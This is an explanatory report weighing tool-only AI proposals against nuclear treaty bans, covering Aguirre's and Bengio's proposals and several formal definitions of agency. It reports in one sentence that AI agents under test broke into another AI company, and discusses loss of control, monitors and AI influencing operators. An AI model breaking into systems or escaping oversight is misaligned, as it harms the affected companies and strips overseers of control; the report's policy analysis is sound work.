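# Whether agency corresponds to the nuclear weapon in proposals for tool-only AI

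## What tool-only proposals would forbid, and why they are compared with nuclear treaties

Tool-only proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) would let people keep building and using AI systems as instruments under human direction, but would forbid highly capable systems that act on their own. Writers on AI policy often compare AI to nuclear technology, and the comparison seems to fit these proposals especially well because nuclear law already allows most countries to run reactors but not to build bombs. If AI tools correspond to reactors and AI agents to bombs, then agency (the pursuit of goals through one's own choice of actions) should be the feature that separates them. But some dangerous uses of AI need no agency, and a great deal of agency is harmless, so a law that copied the nuclear ban and replaced "nuclear weapon" with "agent" might forbid harmless systems and allow dangerous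 ones.

### The nuclear bargain and its appeal

Governments signed the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. In Article I, as reproduced in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985), the five nuclear-weapon states (the US, Russia, the UK, France and China) undertake not to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone. All other members promise not to acquire such devices (Article II) and accept IAEA inspections (Article III). The other half of the bargain is Article IV, under which all members keep an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

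The IAEA has the same two jobs. According to Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), its statute charges it with promoting peaceful nuclear energy and ensuring, as far as it can, that its help does not serve military ends. Its inspectors visit power plants and research reactors to check that states have not moved material into weapons programmes. Chatham House rates the agency's record very highly, apart from a safeguarding failure in Iraq in the late 1980s and its inability to help turn North Korea back from nuclear weapons.

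Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has compared AI with nuclear technology, as Bill Gates did in 2019. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an international AI agency on the scale of the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites these examples but rejects the analogy. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that policy built on the analogy will promise more control over the spread of AI models than governments can deliver. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for human-level AI. However, one idea in the collection is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications, somewhat as nuclear treaties do.

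The most important objection to a tool-only regime is that AI systems can't be cleanly divided into safe and harmful ones. Writers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accept that nuclear technology serves both energy and war, but they see hard lines between the two, since an operator can fuel a power reactor without ever enriching uranium to bomb grade. They find no capability or "mode" that separates harmful AI systems from the rest. They give the example of a system that helps chemists make new drug compounds and could equally help a terrorist make neurotoxins.

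A tool-only proposal is meant to answer that objection by supplying the missing mode. Its supporters grant that the same model can do good and harm, and they propose to sort AI systems instead by how far they act without a person directing them. This may not separate the dangerous systems from the safe ones. The neurotoxin example is a difficult case for the proposal because the terrorist does all the acting.

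### Tools and agents

A navigation app is a tool in the sense relevant here because it proposes a route and leaves the driving to a person, whereas a self-driving car is an agent, though a narrow one, because it takes a destination and drives there itself.

The difference between tools and agents is one of degree. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes a spectrum from passive systems, which mostly provide information and leave the action to the user, to agents, which take actions themselves with more or less involvement from a user. He calls an agent more autonomous the less outside input or oversight it has. A product's position on this spectrum can also change. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, general AI systems were mostly assistants that did not act on their own. This was partly by design, but he thought it was largely because they were not yet competent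 enough to be trusted with complicated actions. He already saw the companies turning towards agents.

### Aguirre's proposal: three properties together

Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and his essay is the fullest statement of the tool-only position. It centers on three properties that he takes the letters in AGI, the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, to stand for: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He says only humans currently combine all three at a high level. He wants nobody to build "full" AGI, which would combine them at or above the level of top human experts, or superintelligence, which would go far beyond that.

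A system with one or two of the properties would stay legal. His examples, put side by side, show how much room that leaves.

| Example | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Under Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | Yes | No | No | Permitted, among the least problematic |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No | Permitted, among the least problematic |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program | No | No | Yes | Permitted, among the least problematic |
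| Limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Permitted, with management |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes | Permitted, under the regulation cars already face |
| Capable, general question-answering system that takes no actions | No | Yes | Yes | Permitted, with management |
| Full AGI and superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |

Aguirre is least comfortable with the systems in the two-property rows, which have wider uses and higher risks, and which he expects to need "major efforts to manage". He does not claim that a tool is safe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger and says the chainsaw is dangerous, but not by nature in the way the tiger is. Presumably he means that a chainsaw injures people because of how they handle it, while a tiger acts for its own reasons, so good handling only reduces the risk.

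The boundary of the forbidden category is also less firm than it looks in a table. Aguirre admits in a footnote that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He mentions two possible remedies, training models with deliberately weak planning ability or building pure "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. The essay does not work out a design for either.

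For the nuclear comparison, it matters that Aguirre's proposal would permit some agents, so long as they are weak or narrow enough. It would ban outright only systems at the top of the scale. A system that is autonomous, general and capable but short of full AGI would face strict liability and heavy regulation, backed by limits on computing power, and its developer could earn lighter treatment by showing that people can control it. Aguirre's glossary also counts "competent but narrow and controllable agents" among its examples of Tool AI.

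A permitted system must stay under meaningful human control, for which he sets two conditions. People must stay deeply and centrally involved in what the system is doing and must not delegate the key decisions to it. To the extent that the system is autonomous, it must also come with guarantees that limit its scope of action. He defines a guarantee as the probability of something happening, together with a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already work this way when they publish a mean time between failures and justify it in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

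Both conditions are harder to meet than they seem. A person can be at the centre of a decision and contribute nothing. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose AI adviser is always right and who ends up only clicking approval. To be meaningfully involved, a person would have to understand the decision, which becomes harder as the system gets faster and better. The demand for a number is harder still to meet. Aguirre holds that general AI systems, as developers now make them, are unpredictable, and he favours formal verification, in which a mathematical proof shows that a program has a certain property, for instance that a person can shut it down. In 2025 he described this as feasible for quite short programs and simple properties. Taken strictly, the demand would keep most general-purpose agents off the market until such proofs become possible for them, which may be what he intends.

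Aguirre draws on nuclear policy for comparisons with computing power and diplomacy, not to equate agents with bombs. He likens large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, and thinks AI chips are easier to police because manufacturers can build security features into them. He also cites nuclear non-proliferation as a case where rivals made agreements out of common interest. His limits would be global, and he says that at least the US and China would each have to decide not to build superintelligence, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals when they joined the NPT. He regards the ban as provisional, since humanity might later choose to build such systems once it understands them and has deliberated about it.

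Aguirre's emphasis has since shifted slightly. On 24 September 2026, in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country for licensing, liability that reaches executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. The one he named was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. World leaders had just debated AI at the UN, and two months earlier AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. He still offered controllable AI tools as the alternative, but the first thing he wanted prohibited was now an activity, rather than the combination of properties he had put first in 2025.

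### Scientist AI: taking the agency out

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, has the same fear of losing control over capable AI but reaches a different conclusion. In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Developers would train this system to understand the world and never to act on it. They suggest that the degree of agency distinguishes a useful tool from a dangerous competitor.

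The design has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data and weights each by its plausibility. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. A biologist might ask how likely a certain compound is to block a certain protein, then decide for herself whether to run the experiment. The system has no lasting goal. Each question has one correct probability given the data, so if training succeeds, the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the biologist. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as requiring all three of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits the affordances to answering questions.

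Aguirre would cap the computing power that goes into AI because he thinks more of it makes a system more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues propose no cap. They argue that extra computing power would make a Scientist AI safer by bringing its answers closer to the one correct probability. They foresee using it to help researchers build superintelligent systems more safely, while Aguirre wants above all to forbid superintelligence. They also foresee using it in ordinary science and as a guardrail that would estimate the harm an agent's next action might do and block the action if the risk were too high.

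Bengio and colleagues propose a research plan rather than a ban. They would like developers and policymakers to prefer the non-agentic path, and they call for legislation and treaties alongside the technical work, but they expect that others may build agents anyway and designed the guardrail for that case. They have not drafted a rule defining an illegal agent. Their argument gives tool-only regimes the best reason for thinking that agency is the right target: if a system could have all the intelligence anyone wants and pose little danger of escaping control, then intelligence can't be what corresponds to the bomb.

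### Harm without agency, agency without harm

There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. A rule against agents may be under-inclusive, permitting harms it was meant to stop. A system that only answers questions could still help someone design a pathogen, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user might use their own design for bioweapons or election propaganda. Aguirre would give an expert virology system extra scrutiny even if it were narrow and passive. The rule may also be over-inclusive, forbidding things that do no harm, since the bidding bot and a self-driving car both pursue goals by choosing their own actions.

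Harm without agency is a more serious problem for Scientist AI than for Aguirre's scheme, since a question-answering system with no limit on its intelligence gives malicious users better advice each year. Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of the system withhold any answer whose estimated harm passes a threshold, backed by security measures and law. That may work, but the protection against misuse would then come from the filter and the law, and the absence of agency would contribute little. Aguirre's scheme also permits capable, general, passive systems, so it faces a milder form of the same problem, because its limits on computing power would restrict what such systems could know and do.

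The existence of harmless agents is hardly an objection to Aguirre's proposal, because he already permits agents that are weak or narrow. He does have to defend giving up a fully autonomous, general and expert system that might have turned out well. He grants that cures for diseases would take longer without one, but answers that people can still have the benefits later if they wait and may lose everything if they rush. The objection applies to Bengio and colleagues only if somebody turns their research plan into a law against agency, which they do not support. They hold that the danger requires intelligence, goals and affordances together, and they allow that developers might safely operate narrow agents, such as one that drives a car or runs a drug-discovery robot. A law that followed their reasoning closely would permit the bidding bot and look much like Aguirre's proposal, because it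 would prohibit a combination of properties that includes agency.

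## What the nuclear treaties forbid, and why the bomb was a workable thing to ban

The nuclear treaties forbid a type of object. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* never defines the weapons and "other nuclear explosive devices" that Articles I and II cover. Article IX comes closest, limiting the status of nuclear-weapon state to countries that had "manufactured and exploded" such a device before 1 January 1967. Any historian could apply that rule without knowing the purpose of the explosion.

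The regional treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean does define them. Article 5, in the text published by the treaty's agency (OPANAL, *Treaty of Tlatelolco*, 2002), defines a nuclear weapon as a device that is "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" and has "a group of characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes". Both conditions depend on what the device could do, whatever its owner intends. A missile or aircraft that carries the device isn't covered if the two are separable, so a country may own missiles without breaking the treaty.

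The word "uncontrolled" refers to a physical difference between a bomb and a steadily running reactor. Both split heavy atoms, and each split releases neutrons that can split more. In the reactor, each fission leads on average to one more, so the power stays level. In a bomb, each fission leads to about two, and a generation takes roughly ten billionths of a second. Eighty doublings give about 1.2 × 10²⁴ fissions, which use up about half a kilogram of uranium and release as much energy as 8,000 tonnes of TNT within a millionth of a second. A reactor can also run out of control in an accident, which is presumably one reason the drafters added the condition about fitness for war.

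That second condition, however, was open to dispute. Article 18 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco lets members set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, even with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons", provided they respect the rest of the treaty, including Article 5. A government could therefore claim that its excavation charge lacked the characteristics of a weapon. The NPT rules out this argument because its phrase "other nuclear explosive devices" covers the charge whether or not it counts as a weapon.

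For a non-nuclear member of the NPT, the result looks like this:

| | Energy released steadily, in a reactor | Energy released as an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian purpose** | Power station: permitted, under inspection | Charge for digging a canal: forbidden |
| **Military purpose** | Submarine engine: permitted, and its fuel may leave inspection | Bomb: forbidden |

The ban depends on whether a nuclear device is explosive, regardless of its purpose. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), writing on IAEA inspections, describe the underlying principle as the "peaceful (or non-explosive) use" of nuclear energy. "Non-explosive" is the more accurate term, since a submarine's reactor is non-explosive without being peaceful. A nuclear charge used to dig a canal is explosive but has a peaceful purpose. Governments have argued over both cases.

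### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Many engineers and officials in the 1950s hoped to use nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and the US Atomic Energy Commission announced the Plowshare Program in June 1958. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, planners considered using the explosives to dig canals, harbours, and road and railway cuttings, and to crack rock underground and free natural gas. An early plan was to dig a harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska with five charges, the largest of 100 kilotons and in a later version 200, but they cancelled it after years of environmental studies. Between December 1961 and May 1973 the programme carried out 27 tests comprising 35 detonations. Twenty-three of the tests were at the Nevada Test Site, and many of those served only to develop better devices.

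The Soviet programme started later and grew much larger. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, using 128 devices with yields from 0.01 to 140 kilotons. Soviet engineers tried 13 applications, including sealing runaway gas wells and disposing of toxic waste. More than half of the explosions were for two applications: hollowing out salt deposits to store gas condensate, and sending shock waves through the Earth's crust and upper mantle to study their structure.

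The NPT's negotiators took the hopes for peaceful nuclear explosions seriously. When they finished the text in 1968, an American commission was studying whether nuclear charges could dig a sea-level canal to replace the one in Panama. Article V promises non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful explosions, through an international body or by bilateral agreement, at a price that covers the devices but none of the research behind them. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from handing over control of a device, so a supplier would have had to fire the charges itself. A customer country could have had a canal dug this way without ever controlling the explosives.

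The ban on owning such charges was deliberately broad, covering even devices that a government might sincerely want for mining. The negotiators had a strong reason for this, which the Atomic Energy Commission had recognised in 1957, before Plowshare began. Designs for peaceful devices and for weapons were, in the department's words, "very similar". The commission could not declassify the designs, although industry would one day need the devices, so it decided to run the whole programme at the Secret level.

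Later work on special devices for peaceful use did not remove the problem. Livermore, the weapons laboratory behind Plowshare, wanted explosives that left little radioactivity. Nordyke, who had directed an arms control centre there, reports that nine tests helped develop an excavation explosive that would put less fission debris into the air than a 20-ton fission blast. For gas wells, the programme developed a device less than 200 mm across, and in 1973 it fired three of these 33-kiloton devices in a single hole. Such devices are cleaner and slimmer than many bombs, and it's hard to see why an army would find them less useful.

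In September 1958 the chief Soviet delegate to a Geneva conference on peaceful atomic energy denounced Plowshare, the American programme for peaceful nuclear explosions, as a "cover" for continued weapons testing. Soviet scientists and politicians had previously praised such explosions, and their government set up its own programme in the mid-1960s. The accusation was partly tactical, but outside observers of a test could not have disproved it.

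In May 1974, India exploded a plutonium device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Whatever Indian officials intended, a country that explodes such a device learns most of what a first weapons test would teach it. India had never joined the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty, but the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. India tested weapons openly in 1998.

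The lost benefits turned out to be small. Freeing natural gas was the most promising American use, and the Department of Energy's history says about $82 million had been invested in it by 1974. Analysts estimated that 25 years of production would recover 15 to 40 percent of that. Engineers were also developing ways to fracture rock with high-pressure fluid, which needed no nuclear device and left no tritium (radioactive hydrogen) in the gas. Nordyke says the programme had cut the projected radiation dose from the gas to under one percent of natural background, but that the American public was unlikely to accept any radioactive product. The *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* concludes that the programme had not shown that large-scale digging was technically or economically feasible.

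The Soviet record is a partial exception. For over twenty years, Soviet ministries routinely used nuclear explosions for gas storage and seismic surveys, so they presumably found them useful, but only for narrow purposes. The Soviet Union ended the programme in 1989 as part of a moratorium on nuclear testing.

Article V then lapsed without being repealed. No nuclear-weapon state ever supplied an explosion under it, and after 1989 neither superpower had a programme that could have supplied one. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) covers peaceful explosions as well as weapons tests, and in 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of it. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, but no government now asserts a right to nuclear excavation.

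In 1968 serious engineers expected peaceful nuclear explosions to be valuable, and Article V compensated the non-nuclear members for giving them up. Evidence that these members had lost little came over the next ten years. This order matters for anyone who wants to copy the ban. If nuclear excavation had turned out to be cheap and clean, the ban would have come under much more pressure, and the nuclear powers' promise to do the digging might not have satisfied anyone.

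### Submarine fuel

The submarine engine is the opposite case, since its purpose is military but the NPT permits it. Under Article III, inspectors check nuclear material in "all peaceful nuclear activities", a phrase that leaves out military activities other than bomb-making. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, calls this a defect. His *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) traces it mainly to Italy and Germany, which intervened in the treaty talks of 1967 and 1968 and then helped to write an exemption into the inspection rules.

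The exemption is in paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model inspection agreement usually known as INFCIRC/153. A state that wants to use nuclear material in a "non-proscribed military activity" must tell the IAEA and make clear that the use won't breach any earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful activities, and that the material won't go into an explosive device while inspections are off. The state and the IAEA then agree, as far as they can, on the period or circumstances of the exemption, and the state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. The IAEA can't approve or reject the military activity and has no right to classified knowledge of it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

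No country has completed such an arrangement yet, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, though Australia, Brazil and South Korea are all discussing one. Australia's plans have been public the longest. It announced the AUKUS submarine pact with Britain and the US in September 2021, and is due to receive complete submarines as well as sealed power units for boats it will build itself. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports negotiations over what inspectors may verify before the fuel enters the exemption, how long the exemption lasts, and when normal inspection returns. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, said the talks were still under way after another round in March 2026.

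Governments disagree more about the process for monitoring submarine fuel than about whether the treaty permits the fuel. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China argued at the IAEA's board in November 2026 that all member states should settle how the agency monitors South Korea's fuel. The US replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO), speaking for the AUKUS partners in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), said the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion. It said states may transfer material at any enrichment level as long as it isn't for weapons and the inspection rules are followed. The IAEA reads the treaty cautiously. Rauf (2022) quotes it as saying that the permission "is inferred" from Articles I and II, which forbid explosive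 devices and don't mention other military uses.

South Korea plans to fuel its naval reactors with uranium enriched to at most 20 percent, well short of the 90 percent or more typical of weapons. Some naval reactors, however, run on weapon-grade uranium, and a non-nuclear state with such a fleet could hold bomb material beyond the reach of routine inspection. Iran now gives naval propulsion as a reason for keeping its highly enriched uranium, according to the Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). Before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, its stock included about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent.

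The rules do consider purpose when they deal with materials. A kilogram of enriched uranium could end up in a power station or a warhead, so nobody can judge it by its form alone. Inspectors look for diversion, which the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) defines as use for a proscribed purpose, namely making a nuclear weapon or other explosive device. "Purpose" here means what the material will become, whatever the motives of the people who want it. INFCIRC/153 adds diversion "for purposes unknown", so a state can't escape suspicion by failing to explain where its uranium went.

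### Six tests of a workable ban

Nuclear history suggests six tests of whether a ban on one form of a technology is workable. The list is this report's own and does not appear in any treaty.

1. The harm lies in the thing itself.
2. Few benign uses are lost with it.
3. A sharp threshold separates it from everything short of it.
4. Inspectors can tell it from its permitted relatives.
5. Outsiders can detect violations.
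6. Most of the feared harm needs it.

The bomb was workable to ban partly because the device itself has the full capacity to destroy a city. Someone must still decide to use it, but whoever acquires one needs only a way to deliver it. The danger of a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, depends on how long the operator runs it and what happens to the product. It is therefore reasonable for the NPT to ban possession of the bomb outright and leave centrifuges legal under inspection.

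The answer on benign uses became clear only in the 1970s, as the two programmes showed. The valuable uses of nuclear technology, above all electricity, never depended on explosions, so Article IV could protect them in full without weakening the ban. This would have been much harder with a technology whose best civilian uses required the forbidden device.

The threshold for a working bomb is very sharp, while the threshold for weapons material is much less so. If a chain reaction stops after 60 doublings instead of 80, the energy falls by a factor of about a million, to roughly that of 8 kilograms of TNT. Almost all of the energy therefore comes from the last few doublings. Enrichment rises continuously. The 2015 agreement with Iran set a limit of 3.67 percent, regulators treat 20 percent as the top of the low-enriched range, and Iran's 60 percent is already close to weapon grade. Diplomats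 chose these limits, and a state can move a long way towards a bomb without crossing the line in Article II.

A nuclear bomb is easy to tell from a reactor, but it was almost impossible to tell from a nuclear charge meant for mining, so the negotiators banned mining charges too. They could not also ban enrichment plants without giving up much of the civilian industry. The IAEA's 1965 inspection rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), already described peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material. The system therefore relies on monitoring what goes into and comes out of enrichment plants.

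Seismic stations abroad can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground. The *Review of Soviet data on the peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* notes that the Soviet Union had described 14 peaceful explosions, while observers had reported many large, unidentified seismic events outside its usual test areas. Nordyke later counted 122 peaceful Soviet explosions, which suggests that many of those events were undeclared explosions. Negotiators in Geneva worried that a state could muffle a test by firing it in a large salt cavity, and seismic stations can't detect a bomb that is built but never tested.

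To detect a bomb before it is tested, inspectors track nuclear material. Under INFCIRC/153, plant operators and governments keep accounts of their nuclear material. The IAEA checks these accounts with its own measurements, then reports how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is. Its checks start after mining and ore processing and concentrate on the stages where the material is closest to being usable in a bomb. The method depends on the fact that a bomb needs kilograms of a rare material. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, roughly what a first bomb might take. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

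Iran also shows how the method fails. The Diario de Pernambuco reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but have not reached Iran's other nuclear sites since the June 2025 strikes. The IAEA says it does not know the exact location of one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it holds nuclear material. Outsiders could tell that inspections had stopped, which is itself a warning, but they can no longer say how much uranium Iran has or where it is.

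The bomb most clearly passes the remaining test, whether most of the feared harm requires the prohibited thing. The treaty's negotiators feared nuclear war, which nobody can fight without nuclear explosives. A reactor can also melt down, and a terrorist can scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Neither would flatten a city, and governments deal with both through separate safety and security rules.

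Some of these tests matter more to a ban than others. When inspectors could not tell mining charges from bombs, negotiators banned both. When inspectors could not rely on seeing the bomb itself, negotiators put its ingredients under inspection. Both changes had drawbacks, but they kept the same target. A ban on something that the feared harm doesn't require can't be repaired in a similar way, because states could obey it perfectly and the harm would still be possible.

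## What agency is, and whether it can be separated from capability

The Treaty of Tlatelolco could define a nuclear weapon in a sentence because the device releases energy in a way that a working reactor does not. A tool-only regime would need a comparable definition of agency. Researchers have proposed several, based variously on how a trained model works, how a company has set it up, or how it behaves. The same system can therefore be an agent under one definition and a tool under another, so which systems a ban covered would depend on the definition lawmakers chose.

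### Six test systems

Six constructed examples make the differences easier to see. None is a real product, though most resemble products on sale.

- A protein-design model takes a description of a target molecule and returns amino-acid sequences that should bind to it. A laboratory decides whether to make any of them.
- A chat assistant answers messages. It can't search the web, run code or remember earlier conversations.
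- A sandboxed coding agent receives a bug report, then edits and runs code on an isolated computer until the tests pass.
- A self-driving car takes a destination and drives there.
- A general agent has internet access and a bank account. Its owner has told it to make an online shop profitable and reads its report once a week.
- A superhuman question-answerer produces only text. Its user, who runs a company, asks it every morning what to do, does exactly that, and describes the results to it the next morning.

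The general agent and the question-answerer could run similar businesses and make the same decisions, but a person would carry out the question-answerer's plans.

### Intelligence, affordances and goals

Bengio and colleagues, who proposed Scientist AI, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. One is intelligence, which covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Another is affordances. Their example of someone without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world.

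Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to define. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a picture classifier trained only to match the data is not. The classifier acquires a preference if its designer gives one category twice the weight of another.

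By this definition, a language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals. Developers usually add some afterwards by training the model to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. However, even a model without this extra training can serve a goal if a program writes the goal into its input and carries out the model's output. Goal-directedness can therefore come from the training or from the software around the model. Affordances come almost entirely from how the model is deployed, while intelligence is mostly a property of the model itself.

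The general agent has a lot of all three. The car has goals and can act, but only on the road, and its intelligence is narrow. The sandbox limits what the coding agent can do but not how well it reasons. The chat assistant has broad intelligence and some goals from its tuning, but it can act only through words.

An AI can have a large effect on the world through words alone. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can act through its human operators. If a user does whatever a question-answering AI recommends, the AI can in practice do anything the user can do. Whether it is an agent then depends on whether it has goals of its own, which the user can't tell from reading good advice.

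### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang separate agency from autonomy. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed a system to operate without its user. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy. A program that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy.

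They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the levels don't depend on the model, they give the same agent, with the same tools, the same research request at each level. At level 1 the user plans the work and opens the sources, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand. At level 2 the user and agent agree on a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time. At level 3 the agent plans and works for long stretches. It consults the user about preferences, but the user may be able to control it only by pausing it and sending comments. The user's involvement shrinks further at levels 4 and 5.

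The chat assistant is at level 1, and so is the protein-design model, if it belongs on the scale at all. The general agent is at level 5, and the car is too when its passenger only watches. The coding agent could be at level 3, 4 or 5, depending on a setting its user can change in seconds.

The question-answerer doesn't fit the scale. Its user takes every action himself, which suggests level 1, but he does none of the long-term planning that a level 1 user is in charge of. The scale would also be difficult to turn into law, because Feng, McDonald and Zhang allow the user to be another AI. That is sensible for engineers who build systems of many agents, but in a statute it would let a company place a hundred agents under the direction of one more and describe all hundred as operating at level 1.

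### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Applying this definition does not require looking inside the system or asking who supervises it. A rock stuck in a pipe can reduce the flow of water as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price.

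In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, 0.3. Suppose the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to choosing left. It should also switch if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. A mouse that just likes turning right would keep choosing right in both cases.

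Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it won't adapt if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its design process does count, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, for most systems that learn by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards), they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which can't adapt once training ends. They regard this as an insight rather than a problem, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

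The self-driving car probably fails the test. If a mechanic swapped the effects of its brake and accelerator, it would presumably keep crashing until engineers retrained it. The coding agent passes, because when a command stops working it reads the error message and tries another. Its weights (the numbers set by training) are as fixed as the car's, but it can learn of a change through its input, much as a person can. The chat assistant may pass for the same reason. To check, someone could tell it that the reader will do the opposite of whatever it advises and see whether it reverses its advice.

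A question-answering system could count as an agent when it recommends actions but as a tool when it makes estimates. A plan for entering a new market should change if customers behave differently, so a system that produces one passes the test for agency. The estimated probability that a certain compound blocks a certain protein should stay the same whatever the reader intends to do with it.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether someone can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden world and as choices that affect that world. Even a machine with no outputs can meet this condition, although its "actions" then exist only in the interpretation. On this account, removing a system's affordances would not remove its agency. That may be right as philosophy, but it would be an awkward basis for a ban, because the ban could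 apply to a machine with no outputs.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming the system pursues a certain goal, compared with assuming it chooses at random:

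$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the way the system actually chooses, and U is the goal, written as a score for each outcome. D runs over the system's decisions, Pa_D is what it can observe when it makes each one, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Each model π* is a hypothetical chooser that achieves some particular level of success at U and is otherwise as random as possible. Because the measure uses whichever π* best predicts the system's choices, a system that pursues a goal clumsily still counts as pursuing it.

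Suppose a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on and goes there 80 percent of the time. The hypothetical chooser that predicts it best also goes there 80 percent of the time. That chooser assigns the mouse's moves an average log-probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding it is as unlikely to happen by chance as always finding it.

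MEG does not depend on the units of U, and it is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect. In small experiments on a grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, the score fell towards zero as the researchers mixed more random moves into a good policy. The score of the best policy for a target also fell when they enlarged the target area, because hitting an easy target is weak evidence of trying when many policies would hit it anyway.

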